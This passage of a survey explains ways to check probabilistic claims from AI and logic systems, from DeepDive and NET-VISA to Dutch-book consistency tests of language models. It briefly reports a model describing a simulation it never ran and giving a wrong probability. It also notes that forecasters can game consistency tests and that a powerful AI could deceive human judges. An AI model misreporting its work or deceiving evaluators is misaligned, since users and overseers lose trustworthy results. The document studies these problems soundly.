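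Clark and Katz also used the system to repair 500 rejected translations, with up to three attempts each. A language model succeeded in 4.8% of cases when it was only told to try again, 22.8% when it was given a short diagnosis of the error, and 62.6% when it was shown acceptable formulas. Those formulas were the readings closest to the model's wrong translation, so an ambiguous sentence could end up with a reading the writer didn't mean.

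FOL-Proof covers only logic without probabilities, but part of its method should extend to ProbLog. A grammar could compare each rule with its sentence, and someone could add conversion rules for phrases such as "in 10% of months". Such phrases can be ambiguous too. For example, one might mean either a conditional probability or the probability of Nilsson's implication.

Other parts of a ProbLog program have no sentence to compare with. "Seldom" doesn't determine a number, so the system would have to abstain. The program assumes that the three facts are independent and that nothing else can stop the pump, but neither assumption is in the engineer's notes. Comparing sentences one at a time can't reveal an omitted cause either. At most, this kind of checker could rule out the first error in the pump's table and confirm the numbers given in the text.

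### Letting experts fix the model in advance

If experts write the rules and numbers before any case arises, the language model only has to extract the facts of each case. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) proposes this for decisions such as who receives a public benefit. Experts write a Bayesian network, which an institution approves and which sits between the language model and the user. The language model reads an applicant's file and proposes values for the network's variables. If the values fit together badly, the network's software prompts the language model to reread the file with a narrower question.

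In Leonelli's example, the model is confident that an applicant is unemployed but finds weak signs of a regular income. The software notices the conflict, and a second reading of the bank statements resolves it. The applicant receives a list of conditions with probabilities and can dispute any of them:

| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| Unemployed | 0.91 |
| Resident | 0.97 |
| Sufficient contributions | 0.88 |
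| No income | 0.83 |
| **Eligible** | **0.87** |

The list is easier to question than a decision alone, but it leaves out the rule that connects the conditions to the result. If an applicant had to meet all four conditions, the probability of eligibility could be at most 0.83, the lowest of the four probabilities. So either the network allows exceptions or the reported 0.87 is a mistake, and an applicant would need the network's conditional probabilities to find out which.

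Leonelli argues that the language model's findings should be entered into the network as uncertain evidence. For example, a model might conclude from the pump's maintenance log that the seal is worn. Treating this as a fact raises the probability of a stop from 0.224 to 0.44. But if the model is four times as likely to reach this conclusion when the seal is worn as when it is not, the probability of a worn seal rises only from 0.1 to 0.31, which raises the probability of a stop to 0.27.

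Nobody knows a general way to derive a number like that factor of four from a language model's internal scores, and Leonelli calls this the mathematical core of the problem. Other open questions are how to map ordinary language onto fixed variables reliably, when to stop sending the model back to the file, and who has the authority to write and change the network. The proposal has not been built. Leonelli also warns that a wrong network can do more harm than a wrong answer from a language model, because people may trust it more when its records are orderly.

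*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proposes probabilistic logic for auditing research on how neural networks work internally. It describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same network behaviour. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their methods made them impossible to compare.

The proposal is for a language model to extract the evidence from a study and pass it to a program written in probabilistic soft logic. One example is the claim that a small part of a network, called a circuit, performs a task and contains nothing unnecessary. The program would receive measurements of how much performance drops when researchers remove each connection. It would then infer how necessary each connection is and how close the circuit is to minimal, and grade the claim.

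Lan and colleagues hope to get calibrated confidence from probabilistic soft logic, but its truth values are not probabilities. A value of 0.9 for "this circuit is minimal" could just mean that the circuit has few unnecessary parts.

The program would also need the right measurements. Lan and colleagues imagine an audit of a medical AI in which a study measures only how probable the label "urgent" becomes. When the auditors compare "urgent" with "not urgent", several parts of the network that had seemed important turn out to have little or no effect. A logic program that received only the probability of "urgent" could still give the study a high grade.

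Lan and colleagues present the idea as a starting point for discussion. They want people to verify every score, and they suggest comparing probabilistic soft logic with other systems. They leave open who would govern the standards and how auditors could check the largest models.

### Stating every premise for critics

*Rigorous Deductive Argumentation for Socially Relevant Issues* (Wehr, 2015) uses ordinary first-order logic even for uncertain questions. Probabilities appear in the premises as numbers, as they would in a mathematics book, and the conclusion follows by ordinary proof. Wehr labels each premise as an assumption, a simplifying assumption, a definition or a mathematical claim that others could prove. A guide explains in plain language what each symbol means.

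A critic has to say exactly what is wrong. For the pump, the five permitted kinds of criticism might look like this:

- The meaning of a term is unclear. (Does a two-second interruption count as stopping?)
- The author treats a vague term as exact. (How worn is "worn"?)
- A mathematical claim needs a proof.
- An assumption is false or unjustified. (The seal and the alarm may not be independent.)
- The English text beside a formula is misleading.

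Wehr aims for proofs in which a reader can judge each premise separately. ProbLog assumes independence and a complete list of causes without stating either in the program. Wehr's approach would make both assumptions explicit premises that a critic can reject.

One of Wehr's worked cases concerns Leighton Hay, who was convicted of a murder at an Ontario nightclub in 2002. A witness had described the gunman as having two-inch dreadlocks, but Hay's hair was short when the police arrested him the next morning. The police found hair clippings in a newspaper in his bathroom. The prosecution later argued that they came from Hay trimming both his beard and the hair on his head on the night of the murder. Hay said they came from an earlier trim of his beard alone.

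Experts measured 89 of the clippings. Only 10 were at most 112.5 micrometres wide, while 89 of 90 hairs later taken from Hay's scalp were that thin. Wehr compares how probable the 89 widths are under each theory. The clippings fall into four groups by width, with 10, 20, 40 and 19 hairs. If *p*₁ to *p*₄ are the proportions of Hay's beard hairs in these groups, the defence's theory gives the widths a probability of

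*p*₁^10 × *p*₂^20 × *p*₃^40 × *p*₄^19.

Under the prosecution's theory, a proportion α of the clippings in the newspaper came from the beard and the rest from the scalp. Each *p* becomes α*p* + (1 − α)*q*, where *q* is the corresponding proportion for scalp hair. Nobody measured Hay's beard at the time, so Wehr averages over a range of possible proportions, and does the same for α.

The result depends on the lowest value of α that the prosecution's theory allows. If that value is 0.849 or less, the widths are more probable under the defence's theory. With α at 0.849, about 13 of the 89 clippings should be scalp hairs, nearly all of them thin, but only 10 thin hairs were found. Even with α at about 0.935, the value most favourable to the prosecution, the widths are only 1.27 times as probable under the prosecution's theory as under the defence's.

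Wehr then restates this condition in a form people can judge more easily. If the trim produced at most 4 beard hairs for every 11 scalp hairs, the evidence can favour the prosecution only if a clipped beard hair was always more than 15 times as likely to end up in the newspaper as a clipped scalp hair, and the prosecution gave no reason to think it was.

Wehr also raises two objections. The assumed range of beard hairs slightly favours the defence, and it excludes hairs wider than 187.5 micrometres, which some men have. Adding a fifth group for wider hairs addresses both objections and lowers the figure from 15 to 13.9. One mathematical step uses numerical calculations without error bounds, but Wehr expects the assumptions to be easier to attack.

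The conclusion is only that the clippings are not evidence of guilt. In 2013, the Supreme Court of Canada ordered a new trial because of the new hair analysis that Wehr uses, and the prosecution dropped the charge in 2014.

The method takes a lot of work, and Wehr recommends it for disputed questions when there is plenty of time. Wehr found tedium to be the hardest obstacle. A language model might now reduce the tedium by drafting the premises and the proof, but people would still have to judge the premises.

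### Programs written after the answer

A language model may start with 0.22 and then write a program that produces it. This makes no difference to the calculation, just as Cole's audience didn't need to know how he had found his factors.

Premises are easier to manipulate in a probabilistic program than in a Lean proof. A reader would notice if a mathematician using Lean added an axiom to suit a theorem, but the author of a pump program chooses all the numbers. The pump repair is worth its price only if the program returns a probability above 0.15. An owner who wants to avoid the repair could change the probability of a power cut from 0.2 to 0.12. The program would then return 0.146, and nothing in it would look suspicious.

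The prosecution in Hay's case changed its theory after new tests showed that most of the clippings were probably beard hairs. Wehr finds the change suspicious but still examines the new theory on its merits, though without letting the prosecution choose α from the hair widths, because the theory is supposed to predict those widths.

In OrLog, the program produces the final number, but nobody can see why the language model gave a basic statement a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.6. Leonelli's network would at least fix the rules before anyone looks at a particular case. BIRD and ANCHOR go part of the way by first listing factors for the general situation, so that the details of the case don't bias the list.

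The pump's owner could publish the rules and probabilities at the start of the year and let the program calculate each month's figure from new inspections. This would stop anyone from adjusting the premises to get a particular answer, though the premises could still be false. A third party could also test the same program over many months.

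## What these systems achieved in use

Two large systems have been tested against human work for years. DeepDive, developed at the University of Wisconsin and Stanford, read scientific papers and built databases from them. NET-VISA finds earthquakes and explosions in signals from a worldwide sensor network, for the organisation that monitors the ban on nuclear tests. In both systems, experts decided what the model would contain, and a program learned most of its numbers from data.

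### Reading papers about fossils

The Paleobiology Database records which fossils scientists have found, where they found them, and how old the surrounding rocks are. By 2014, more than 380 scientists had spent about nine person-years entering facts, mostly from some 40,000 publications. In *A Machine Reading System for Assembling Synthetic Paleontological Databases*, Peters, Zhang and colleagues (2014) tested whether a DeepDive program, PaleoDeepDive, could do the same work.

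PaleoDeepDive treats each possible fact as a statement that may be true or false. One such statement is that the Tsingyuan Formation, a body of rock, dates from the Namurian, a span of geological time. Weighted rules connect the statement to features of the text, such as the words between the two names, and to other statements. For example, the Namurian is part of the Carboniferous, so evidence that the formation is Carboniferous also supports a Namurian date. The program learns from data how much weight to give this evidence.

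The weights take their meaning from Markov logic. *Feature Engineering for Knowledge Base Construction* (Ré, Sadeghian and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a rule that one person is unlikely to have two spouses. With a weight of −2, the rule multiplies the score of any world in which one person has two spouses by *e*^−2, or 0.135. If there is no other evidence about two possible marriages of the same person, the probability that both are true falls from 0.25 to 0.04. A probability above zero is sensible because people remarry and the model ignores dates.

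PaleoDeepDive learned its weights from examples of correct facts, which it took from the volunteers' database. If the database gave the age of a formation, the program could use sentences that mentioned both the formation and that age as training examples, although some of those sentences were about something else. Peters and colleagues found that 2% of the database's references would have been enough for a comparable result.

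The full collection had 294,463 documents. The model had more than 200 million true-or-false statements, 300 million connections between them and 12 million distinct weights. DeepDive estimated the probabilities by Gibbs sampling, which starts from one possible world and repeatedly redraws each statement's truth value at random, given the current values of the statements connected to it. A statement's estimated probability is the share of samples in which it is true.

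On a machine with 40 processor cores, drawing 1,000 samples of the whole model took 28 minutes, but recognising the printed text and analysing its grammar could take hundreds of thousands of machine hours. If the 1,000 samples were independent, an estimate of 0.95 would have a standard error of about 0.007. Successive Gibbs samples resemble each other, so the real error is usually larger, and the program gives no proven bound on it.

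### How PaleoDeepDive compared with the volunteers

Peters and colleagues compared the two databases on 11,782 documents that both the volunteers and the program had read. Most of the comparison concerned opinions about classification, such as "this genus belongs to that family".

| | PaleoDeepDive | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions extracted | 192,365 | 79,913 |
| Error rate estimated by eight scientists | 10% (±6) | 14% (±5) |

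The error rates come from a test in which the scientists judged the same 481 opinions from five documents without knowing which system had produced them. Their estimates varied widely, partly because they disagreed about what counts as an opinion, so the test doesn't show that the program was more accurate. In another blind test, assessors compared 100 opinions from each database with the original papers. At least 92% of the program's opinions were correct, which was no worse than the volunteers' result.

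The program also had an easier task. It could extract only two kinds of opinion: that one group belongs to another, and that two names mean the same group. These make up about 95% of the opinions in the volunteers' database. Many of the program's additional opinions were simple ones that volunteers often didn't bother to enter, such as that a species belongs to its genus.

PaleoDeepDive and the volunteers both missed many facts. The program's recall, the share of the volunteers' entries that it also found, ranged from 21% to 69% depending on the type of fact. In ten documents chosen to examine the types with the lowest recall, only about 18% of the program's facts were in the volunteers' database, and about 11% of the volunteers' facts were in the program's. A reader could trust most of the facts in either database, but could conclude little from a fact's absence. ProbLog, however, would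 count every missing fact as false, because it makes the closed-world assumption.

Failures to recognise printed text caused 56% of the omissions that Peters and colleagues examined. Problems with tables caused another 29%, and better rules about geology would have done little to fix those. The remaining 15% came from a lack of language features for handling complicated sentences.

The comparison also found that about half of the ages the volunteers' database assigned to fossils did not appear in the cited paper. Volunteers had often entered a better age from another source, which made scientific sense but left later readers unable to trace the age. PaleoDeepDive kept each fact attached to the passage it came from, so a reader could compare the two. The assessors did this for their samples but did not check how the program had calculated a fact's probability.

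Peters and colleagues also used both databases to plot how the number of genera changed over hundreds of millions of years. The curves rose and fell at similar times. This similarity is weaker evidence that individual facts are accurate, because random errors can cancel out in such large totals.

### What the developers did with the probabilities

DeepDive's developers used the probabilities to decide what to fix. For each type of fact, the program drew a calibration plot, which groups candidate facts by their stated probability and shows what share of each group is correct. It also plotted how many candidates had each probability. In a well-tuned system, most are near 0 or 1.

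The plot for the ages of rock formations had a cluster of facts with probabilities between 0.5 and 0.6. Ré and colleagues took this as a sign that some type of example lacked useful features. A developer would then read some of these examples, add features or training data, and run the program again. The developers looked for errors in one set of documents and measured accuracy on another, to avoid writing rules that fitted only the errors they had seen.

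PaleoDeepDive released only facts with a probability of at least 0.95. If the probabilities were right, at least 95% of the released facts should have been correct on average. The assessors' lowest accuracy estimate was 92%, but a sample of 100 facts could easily fall that far below 95% by chance.

DeepDive originally had its own language based on Markov logic. Ré and colleagues report that scientists found it unfamiliar, so the developers let users write features in almost any programming language, with SQL, the standard database language, for large operations. This made the system easier to use but the premises harder for an outsider to inspect, because a feature could now be any Python program instead of a Markov logic formula with a fixed meaning.

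### What became of DeepDive

Other groups used DeepDive on different kinds of text. *Large-scale extraction of gene interactions from full-text literature using DeepDive* describes a version that searched for pairs of interacting genes and accepted those with a probability of at least 0.90. Another version processed about 90 million online advertisements for sex work to help police find trafficking victims. Of the phone numbers it extracted, 99.5% were correct, compared with 93% for human annotators.

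In 2017 Apple bought Lattice Data, a company founded to commercialise DeepDive. The researchers had by then begun work on Snorkel, which uses probability at an earlier stage. Users write short rules, which may conflict, to label training examples. Snorkel estimates each rule's accuracy, combines their labels, and uses the result to train another model. The expert's rules help train the model but no longer have to be part of the calculation behind each answer, so the rules alone can't explain why the model gave a particular answer.

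### Detecting nuclear tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a network of stations that record vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans and very low-frequency sound in the air. Its data centre in Vienna has to work out which signals came from the same event. A program proposes a list of events, and analysts correct it and add events the program missed.

The languages in the earlier sections usually start with a list of individuals, such as 100 pumps, but nobody can list next month's earthquakes. The thesis *Model-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* presents NET-VISA as an open-universe probability model, in which the number of events is uncertain. The model describes where and how often events occur, how their waves travel through the earth, how likely each station is to detect them, and how often noise produces a false detection.

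An example with invented numbers shows how such a model weighs evidence. Suppose the odds of an event at a certain place and time are 1 to 1,000,000 before anyone looks at the signals. Four stations then record signals at the expected moments, and each signal is 100 times as likely if there was an event as if there was only noise. The odds become 100 to 1 in favour of an event. A fifth station, which detects nine out of ten such events, records nothing. That result is about a tenth as likely if there was an event as if there was not, so the odds fall to about 10 to 1.

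This multiplication assumes that the stations' errors are independent once we know where and when the event happened. An error in the assumed speed of the waves could affect several stations at once and make the result look more certain than it is.

NET-VISA searches for the set of events that best explains all the detections. It proposes new events, moves them, reassigns detections between events, and deletes events that explain too little. The search is heuristic, so it may miss the best set. A checker could recalculate the returned set's score and compare it with the score of any proposed alternative, but this wouldn't prove that no better set exists.

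Analysts check the events by examining the recorded signals. The system also stores a score for each event and for each signal assigned to it, so a reader can see which signals the event depends on.

One worry was that the model might miss a nuclear test in a place without earthquakes, because it assigns a low probability to events there. For North Korea's 2013 test, the model's logarithmic score was 821.5, to which the location contributed only −12.7. Across all events in that year's test data, the location's contribution ranged from −4.4 to −23.8. These contributions are so small compared with the total score that the model would have detected an explosion recorded this clearly in any location. A small explosion recorded by only a few stations would have a much lower score, so its location could matter more.

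### From 60% fewer missed events to 4.6% more events

In the thesis, NET-VISA missed about 60% fewer events than Global Association, the program that the data centre was using. The test used data from the network but was run outside daily operations. Global Association dated from the 1990s and had many settings that people had to tune by hand.

The data centre later ran the two programs side by side on the same detections. The table compares their lists for July 2018 to July 2019 with the bulletin that analysts had reviewed.

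| | Global Association | NET-VISA |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the bulletin's events that the program found | 69.75% | 86.36% |
| Share of the program's events that were not in the bulletin | 55.90% | 52.54% |

NET-VISA missed 13.64% of the bulletin's events and Global Association missed 30.25%, so NET-VISA missed 55% fewer, which is close to the thesis's figure. Analysts had used both systems' lists to produce the bulletin, so this wasn't an independent test. But in an offline run on 2013 data, NET-VISA also recovered more independently confirmed events than either Global Association or the analysts.

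More than half of the events on each list did not reach the bulletin. Some were false, but others were real events with too few signals to meet the official criteria.

Since January 2018, analysts have used NET-VISA as an additional source. They first review Global Association's list and then the events that only NET-VISA has found. *Interactive analysis prospective on implementation of the NET-VISA* (Qorbani, Ali and colleagues, 2022) compared three periods of 1,200 days, two before the change and one after. The Late Event Bulletin, which includes events too small for the official bulletin, had 4.6% more events after the change, or about seven more a day. The number of events analysts found by scanning for missed ones rose by 17.9%.

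The increase is much smaller than the thesis's 60% because analysts had already been finding many of the events that Global Association missed. When NET-VISA finds such an event first, it saves the analyst work but doesn't make the bulletin longer. Qorbani and colleagues also considered changes in earthquake activity and station performance, and attribute the increase to NET-VISA, though a comparison between periods can't rule out every other cause.

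The official criteria, which set the minimum evidence for an event, reduce the benefit further because NET-VISA can rate an event as probable on evidence that does not meet them. According to Nikolova and Spiliopoulos (2023), NET-VISA performed better than Global Association, but applying the criteria to its output reduced its performance by 5%.

The criteria were partly meant to limit the analysts' workload, so an event that fails them may still be real. The share of events in the Late Event Bulletin that did not reach the official bulletin rose from 4% in 2002 to 26% in 2022, as the number of stations grew. Nikolova and Spiliopoulos therefore suggest revising the criteria. That decision depends on what the bulletin is for, so improving the probability model would not resolve it.

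### NET-VISA's present status

NET-VISA used to relearn its parameters every week from recent bulletins, and experts worried that a training error could disrupt daily work. *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA* (Shashkin, Khukhuudei et al., 2025) describes a version that learns from about ten years of data and then keeps the same parameters for a year or longer.

In a test covering about eight weeks, the share of the analysts' events that NET-VISA found rose from 77% to 78%. A combined error measure that Shashkin and colleagues also used, which counts a missed event about ten times as heavily as a false one, fell from 0.233 to 0.228. The gains are small, but fixed numbers also make the model easier to audit, because an outsider can examine one version instead of a new one each week.

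In 2025, the CTBTO's technical working group approved this version of NET-VISA to replace Global Association's list as the analysts' starting point. CTBTO (2026) calls the approval a major advance but does not report that the data centre has made the switch.

Analysts will still have to look for events that the automatic list misses. Ali, Alamneh and Rambolamanana (2025), in *Evaluating the Contribution of Scanning Processes to the International Data Centre*, found that this scanning still improves the bulletins significantly. They recommend improving the automatic list to reduce this work.

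### School science questions

Markov logic had less success with school science. Khot, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2015), in *Exploring Markov Logic Networks for Question Answering*, tried to answer multiple-choice questions from elementary-school exams with rules extracted from textbooks. The rules were incomplete and sometimes wrong, so Markov logic seemed suitable because it allows exceptions.

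The difficulty was connecting the rules to the questions. Suppose a textbook says that thick fur keeps animals warm, and a question asks how a heavy coat helps a fox in winter. The program has to work out that a fox is an animal and that "heavy coat" means thick fur here. The number of statements grows quickly as the program considers more possible matches between phrases, but if it considers only a few, one missing match can block the whole argument.

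Khot and colleagues tried three designs. The first used the extracted rules directly as Markov logic formulas. The second treated each rule as a description of typical things, which made the model much smaller but brittle. The third, called Praline, used Markov logic to match words and phrases and to control how the program moved from one rule to the next. Praline improved accuracy by 15% and ran about ten times as fast as the other two designs.

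Praline's logic gave a chain of rules that a person could inspect, but despite the extra work, Praline was only about as accurate as simple methods that compared the words in a question with the words in a text.

Language models have since become much better at such questions, as GPT-4o's score with Bonsai on a different set of science questions suggests. Few people would now choose hand-designed word matching to answer them.

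### Known structure or better learning?

These cases fit two explanations. Probabilistic languages may work where experts know the structure of the domain, as they do for seismic waves, or they may have worked mainly until learned models became good enough to replace them.

NET-VISA is the best evidence for the first explanation. Physicists know how long a wave takes to reach a station, so the program doesn't have to learn this from examples. Nuclear tests are also too rare to provide many examples. North Korea is the only country known to have tested a nuclear weapon since 1998, and it had conducted six tests by 2017. A model based on physics can apply what it has learned from earthquakes to an explosion in a new place.

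NET-VISA outperformed an older program with hand-tuned settings, but the comparisons above don't show whether it would beat a modern neural network trained on the same signals. NET-VISA is also partly a learned model, since it learns most of its parameters from past bulletins, and the CTBTO calls it a machine learning application.

The work on text fits the second explanation better. Experts could enter into PaleoDeepDive the fact that the Namurian is part of the Carboniferous, but nobody could list every way a paper might state a rock's age. Most of the omissions Peters and colleagues examined began with text or tables the program couldn't read, and learned models are well suited to that kind of problem. Answering the science questions also depended more on recognising similar phrases than on long chains of reasoning.

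Recent systems often give the two tasks to different programs. In OrLog, the search system described earlier, the logic covers only the part whose structure is known, which is the meaning of "and", "or" and "not" in the query. A language model judges the rest. OrLog is still a research system.

For the pump, an engineer could write the rules and a language model could read the maintenance log. People would need to check a sample of the model's findings against the original log entries, as was done for PaleoDeepDive.

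## Testing stated probabilities against each other and against events

If an AI states only that the pump will stop this month with probability 0.22, and gives no premises or rules, a third party has no program or calculation to check. They can still ask the AI for related probabilities and test whether they are all consistent, or compare many of its claims with what happened.

### Bets that lose whatever happens

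Suppose an AI gives a pump a 0.3 probability of stopping this month and, in another conversation, a 0.8 probability of running all month. We can treat each probability as the fair price of a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. Somebody who trusts both figures would buy the two tickets for $0.30 and $0.80, or $1.10 in total. Exactly one ticket will pay $1, so the buyer loses $0.10 whatever the pump does. If the figures were 0.2 and 0.7, somebody who trusted them would sell both tickets for a total of $0.90 and have to pay out $1, again losing $0.10.

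This argument is usually credited to Bruno de Finetti's *La prévision* (1937), although Frank Ramsey had mentioned the idea earlier. De Finetti called prices incoherent if some combination of bets, now known as a Dutch book, guarantees a loss. Prices that violate the laws of probability always allow a Dutch book. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, R. Sherman Lehman and John Kemeny independently proved in 1955 that prices obeying those laws never do. Hailperin's linear programs therefore test for this same coherence.

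The list of bets is a certificate of incoherence. A checker works out the result of the bets in every possible world and confirms that it is always a loss. That takes two lines for the pump, but it can be hard if the statements have complicated logical connections. In 2025, for example, somebody might have sold a ticket for $0.90 that pays $1 if the Riemann hypothesis is true. The computer-checked proof that Alpöge released in November 2026 showed that it is true. The seller was therefore certain to lose $0.10, but nobody had a proof of this in 2025.

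Philosophers disagree about whether a Dutch book shows that someone is irrational. For a bet that pays $1 if the Riemann hypothesis is true, a price of $0.90 may match the evidence better than $1, even if the hypothesis is true. People can also refuse to bet, and taking the other side of the same bets would give them a sure gain. A third party doesn't need to settle this dispute, because incoherent probabilities cannot all be right.

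Coherent probabilities can still all be wrong. Suppose an AI confuses each statement about why the pump stops with its opposite, and so assigns probability 0.8 to a power cut, 0.9 to a worn seal and 0.7 to a missed alarm. If the three are independent, these figures imply a probability of 0.926 that the pump stops. The four figures are coherent, but the correct ones are 0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.224.

A ProbLog program always passes the coherence test because all its answers come from one distribution, so the test is more useful for figures that an AI states directly. A reader could also ask the AI in a new conversation how probable a power cut is, and compare the answer with the figure in the program.

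### A game between two learning systems

In *Learning and logic*, an essay on the website Arbital, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposes using contradictions to train a system. The essay concerns statements that are precise but too hard to evaluate, such as a claim about the output of a program that would take too long to run. We could train a system on easier statements that we can evaluate, but we would have to trust its probabilities for the hard ones without being able to test them.

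Christiano's alternative is a game between two learning systems, P and A. P assigns probabilities to logical sentences, and A looks for contradictions between them. A can make four kinds of challenge:

- The probability of a sentence must equal the probability that it is true together with some other sentence, plus the probability that it is true without the other one.
- A general sentence includes its instances, so "every pump has a seal" must be as probable as "every pump has a seal, and pump 7 has a seal".
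- Obviously equivalent sentences must have the same probability.
- A sentence that somebody has observed to be true must have probability 1.

A challenges P with a set of sentences, and separate copies of P assign a probability to each one. If the probabilities conflict, P receives a penalty based on how far they are from the nearest consistent set, and A receives a reward. If no challenge can reveal a conflict, the probabilities must come from a single distribution that agrees with the observations. A can also make P learn the result of a long computation by challenging it on one step at a time.

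P will never survive every challenge, so its probabilities will be consistent only for the kinds of question A tends to ask. Christiano calls this the problem of relevance and considers the scheme useless without a solution. If we want to know whether the pump will stop, it doesn't help if A mostly finds contradictions in P's probabilities about prime numbers. We could reward A for questions that P's own probabilities link to the statement we care about, or train another system to judge relevance. Christiano finds no principled reason to expect either to work.

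The other problem is that good reasoning requires more than logic. Suppose a type of seal has failed early in nine factories out of ten, and P gives it a 0.01 probability of failing early in the next one. This is probably a bad estimate, but it contradicts none of the observations, so A cannot challenge it.

A can handle mathematical induction, although it looks like another such case. Suppose P is confident that a property holds for 0, and that whenever it holds for a number it also holds for the next, but doubts that it holds for 1,000,000. A can ask about 500,000 and keep halving the gap. After about 20 questions, A finds a number for which P is confident the property holds, followed by one for which P doubts it, which conflicts with P's general rule. Christiano suspects that this is a lucky feature of induction.

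People could judge the less formal arguments, but a powerful AI would then have a reason to deceive them. These judges would also have to decide how serious each partial inconsistency is, whereas a logical contradiction is either present or absent.

### What language models do

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested whether language models contradict themselves about real events. They took questions from prediction markets and news articles and had GPT-4o write related ones, such as negations, rewordings and combinations with "and" or "or". They asked the models each question in a separate query and checked the answers against ten consistency rules. A set of answers counted as a violation if it was at least as inconsistent as giving an event probability 0.5 and its negation 0.6.

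OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, violated the negation rule for 58% of the market questions and 52% of the news questions. The rule requires the probabilities of an event and its negation to add up to 1. The measure of violation gives more weight to contradictions near 0 and 1. For example, 0.5 and 0.6 miss a total of 1 by 0.1, as do 0.89 and 0.01, but the second pair counts nearly six times as much. This weighting makes sense for rare accidents, where the difference between 0.01 and 0.11 matters a great deal.

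More consistent models also tended to predict better. Paleka and colleagues measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower scores are better. The correlation between overall inconsistency and the Brier score was 0.62 for market questions and 0.49 for news questions. It reached 0.92 for one rule about conditional probabilities, but was −0.36 for the negation rule on news questions. The study tested few forecasters, and stronger models may simply be better at both consistency and prediction.

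Paleka and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini's answers with nearby consistent ones, using one or two of the rules. The new answers broke those rules less often, but they were not reliably more accurate or more consistent with the other rules. A forecaster could also learn to pass a test without knowing anything, since answering 50% to every question satisfies the rules for negation and rewording.

Newer models still contradict themselves. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, about a stock's movement the next day. They divided the possible movements into four ranges, which combine into 14 events that are neither certain nor impossible. They used 100 combinations of stock and date, with a separate session for every event.

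In one case, a model gave probability 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise and 0.8167 to "a small fall or a small rise". Someone could buy $1 tickets on the fall and the rise for a total of $0.7833 and sell a $1 ticket on the combined event for $0.8167. The payouts cancel, leaving a profit of $0.0334 on the three tickets, or about 1.1 cents per dollar staked. The largest guaranteed profit per dollar also measures how far the probabilities are from coherence. Here, changing each by about 0.011 would remove the contradiction.

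The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The models therefore differed in coherence by a factor of about 100, while their Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The models' rankings by coherence and by Brier score were still similar, with a correlation of 0.91.

Andrews and Sarkar then varied the questions for GPT-OSS-120B. Its answers became less coherent when the question included a relevant news headline, or when the user mentioned feeling optimistic or having a gut feeling of about 70%. Random variation wasn't the main cause, since 95% of the answers were identical in all five runs. When the model had to give all 14 probabilities in one answer, the incoherence almost disappeared.

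Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar effect with questions about politics, technology and business. They tested three models on 30 scenarios involving negations, rewordings and increasingly strict thresholds. These are some of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers from separate conversations:

| Statement | Probability | Related statement | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
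| China blockades or quarantines Taiwan before September 2026 | 35% | China does not | 88% |
| Russia controls at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October 2026 | 60% | Russia controls at least 75% | 80% |
| At least 1,000 people die in direct conflict between India and Pakistan before 2027 | 3% | The death toll reaches four figures | 10% |

The two tickets on Taiwan would cost $1.23. When asked related questions in separate conversations, the models gave contradictory probabilities in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. Within one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. If a model's earlier answer of 35% is in the conversation, it only has to subtract that from 100% to be consistent, so a third party should ask related questions in separate conversations.

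The tester also has to get the logic right. Filbry and colleagues treated two questions as equivalent, one on whether courts would "block" a rule on postal voting and the other on whether they would "strike down" the rule. But a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, so Qwen 2.5 32B's answers of 70% and 60% may be coherent.

Filbry and colleagues also tested how models revise probabilities after new evidence. They invented several proteins, told the model how measurements of each one vary, and asked which protein had produced a given measurement. Gemma 4 31B gave the most likely protein a probability of 0.643 without a reasoning step and 0.967, the correct value, with one.

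A harder version required a simulation. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could not run code, it described a simulation it had not run and gave one protein a probability of 0.847 instead of 0.261. Its probabilities for the four proteins added up to 1, so checking the total would not have revealed the error. When it could run code, its figures were close to the correct ones.

### Comparing claims with events

A forecaster is calibrated if claims come true as often as their stated probabilities suggest. Of the claims with probability 0.7, about 70% should come true. Suppose 100 pumps have separate power supplies and 22 of them stop this month. Three forecasters made these claims in advance:

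| Forecaster | Claims | Pumps that stopped | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.22 for all 100 | 22 | 0.172 |
| Inspector | 0.7 for 20 pumps, 0.1 for the other 80 | 14 and 8 | 0.114 |
| Overconfident inspector | 0.95 for the same 20, 0.02 for the other 80 | 14 and 8 | 0.132 |

Of the 20 pumps with probability 0.7, the 14 that stopped contribute (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 each and the 6 that ran contribute 0.7² = 0.49 each, for a total of 4.2. In the other group, 8 pumps contribute 0.81 each and 72 contribute 0.01 each, for a total of 7.2. Dividing the sum of 11.4 by 100 pumps gives the inspector's score of 0.114.

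The base-rate forecaster is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the owner choose which pumps to repair. The overconfident inspector is badly calibrated, since only 70% of the pumps given a probability of 0.95 stopped. But the inspector still identifies the risky pumps and gets a better score than the base-rate forecaster, who would rank higher on calibration alone.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters can expect their best score by stating the probability they believe. If the event has probability *q* and the forecaster states *p*, the expected score is

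*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The last term doesn't depend on *p*, so the score is lowest when *p* equals *q*. The logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is also proper. It penalizes false certainty more heavily than the Brier score does. The penalty is infinite if an event that the forecaster called impossible happens, while the Brier score for one claim never exceeds 1.

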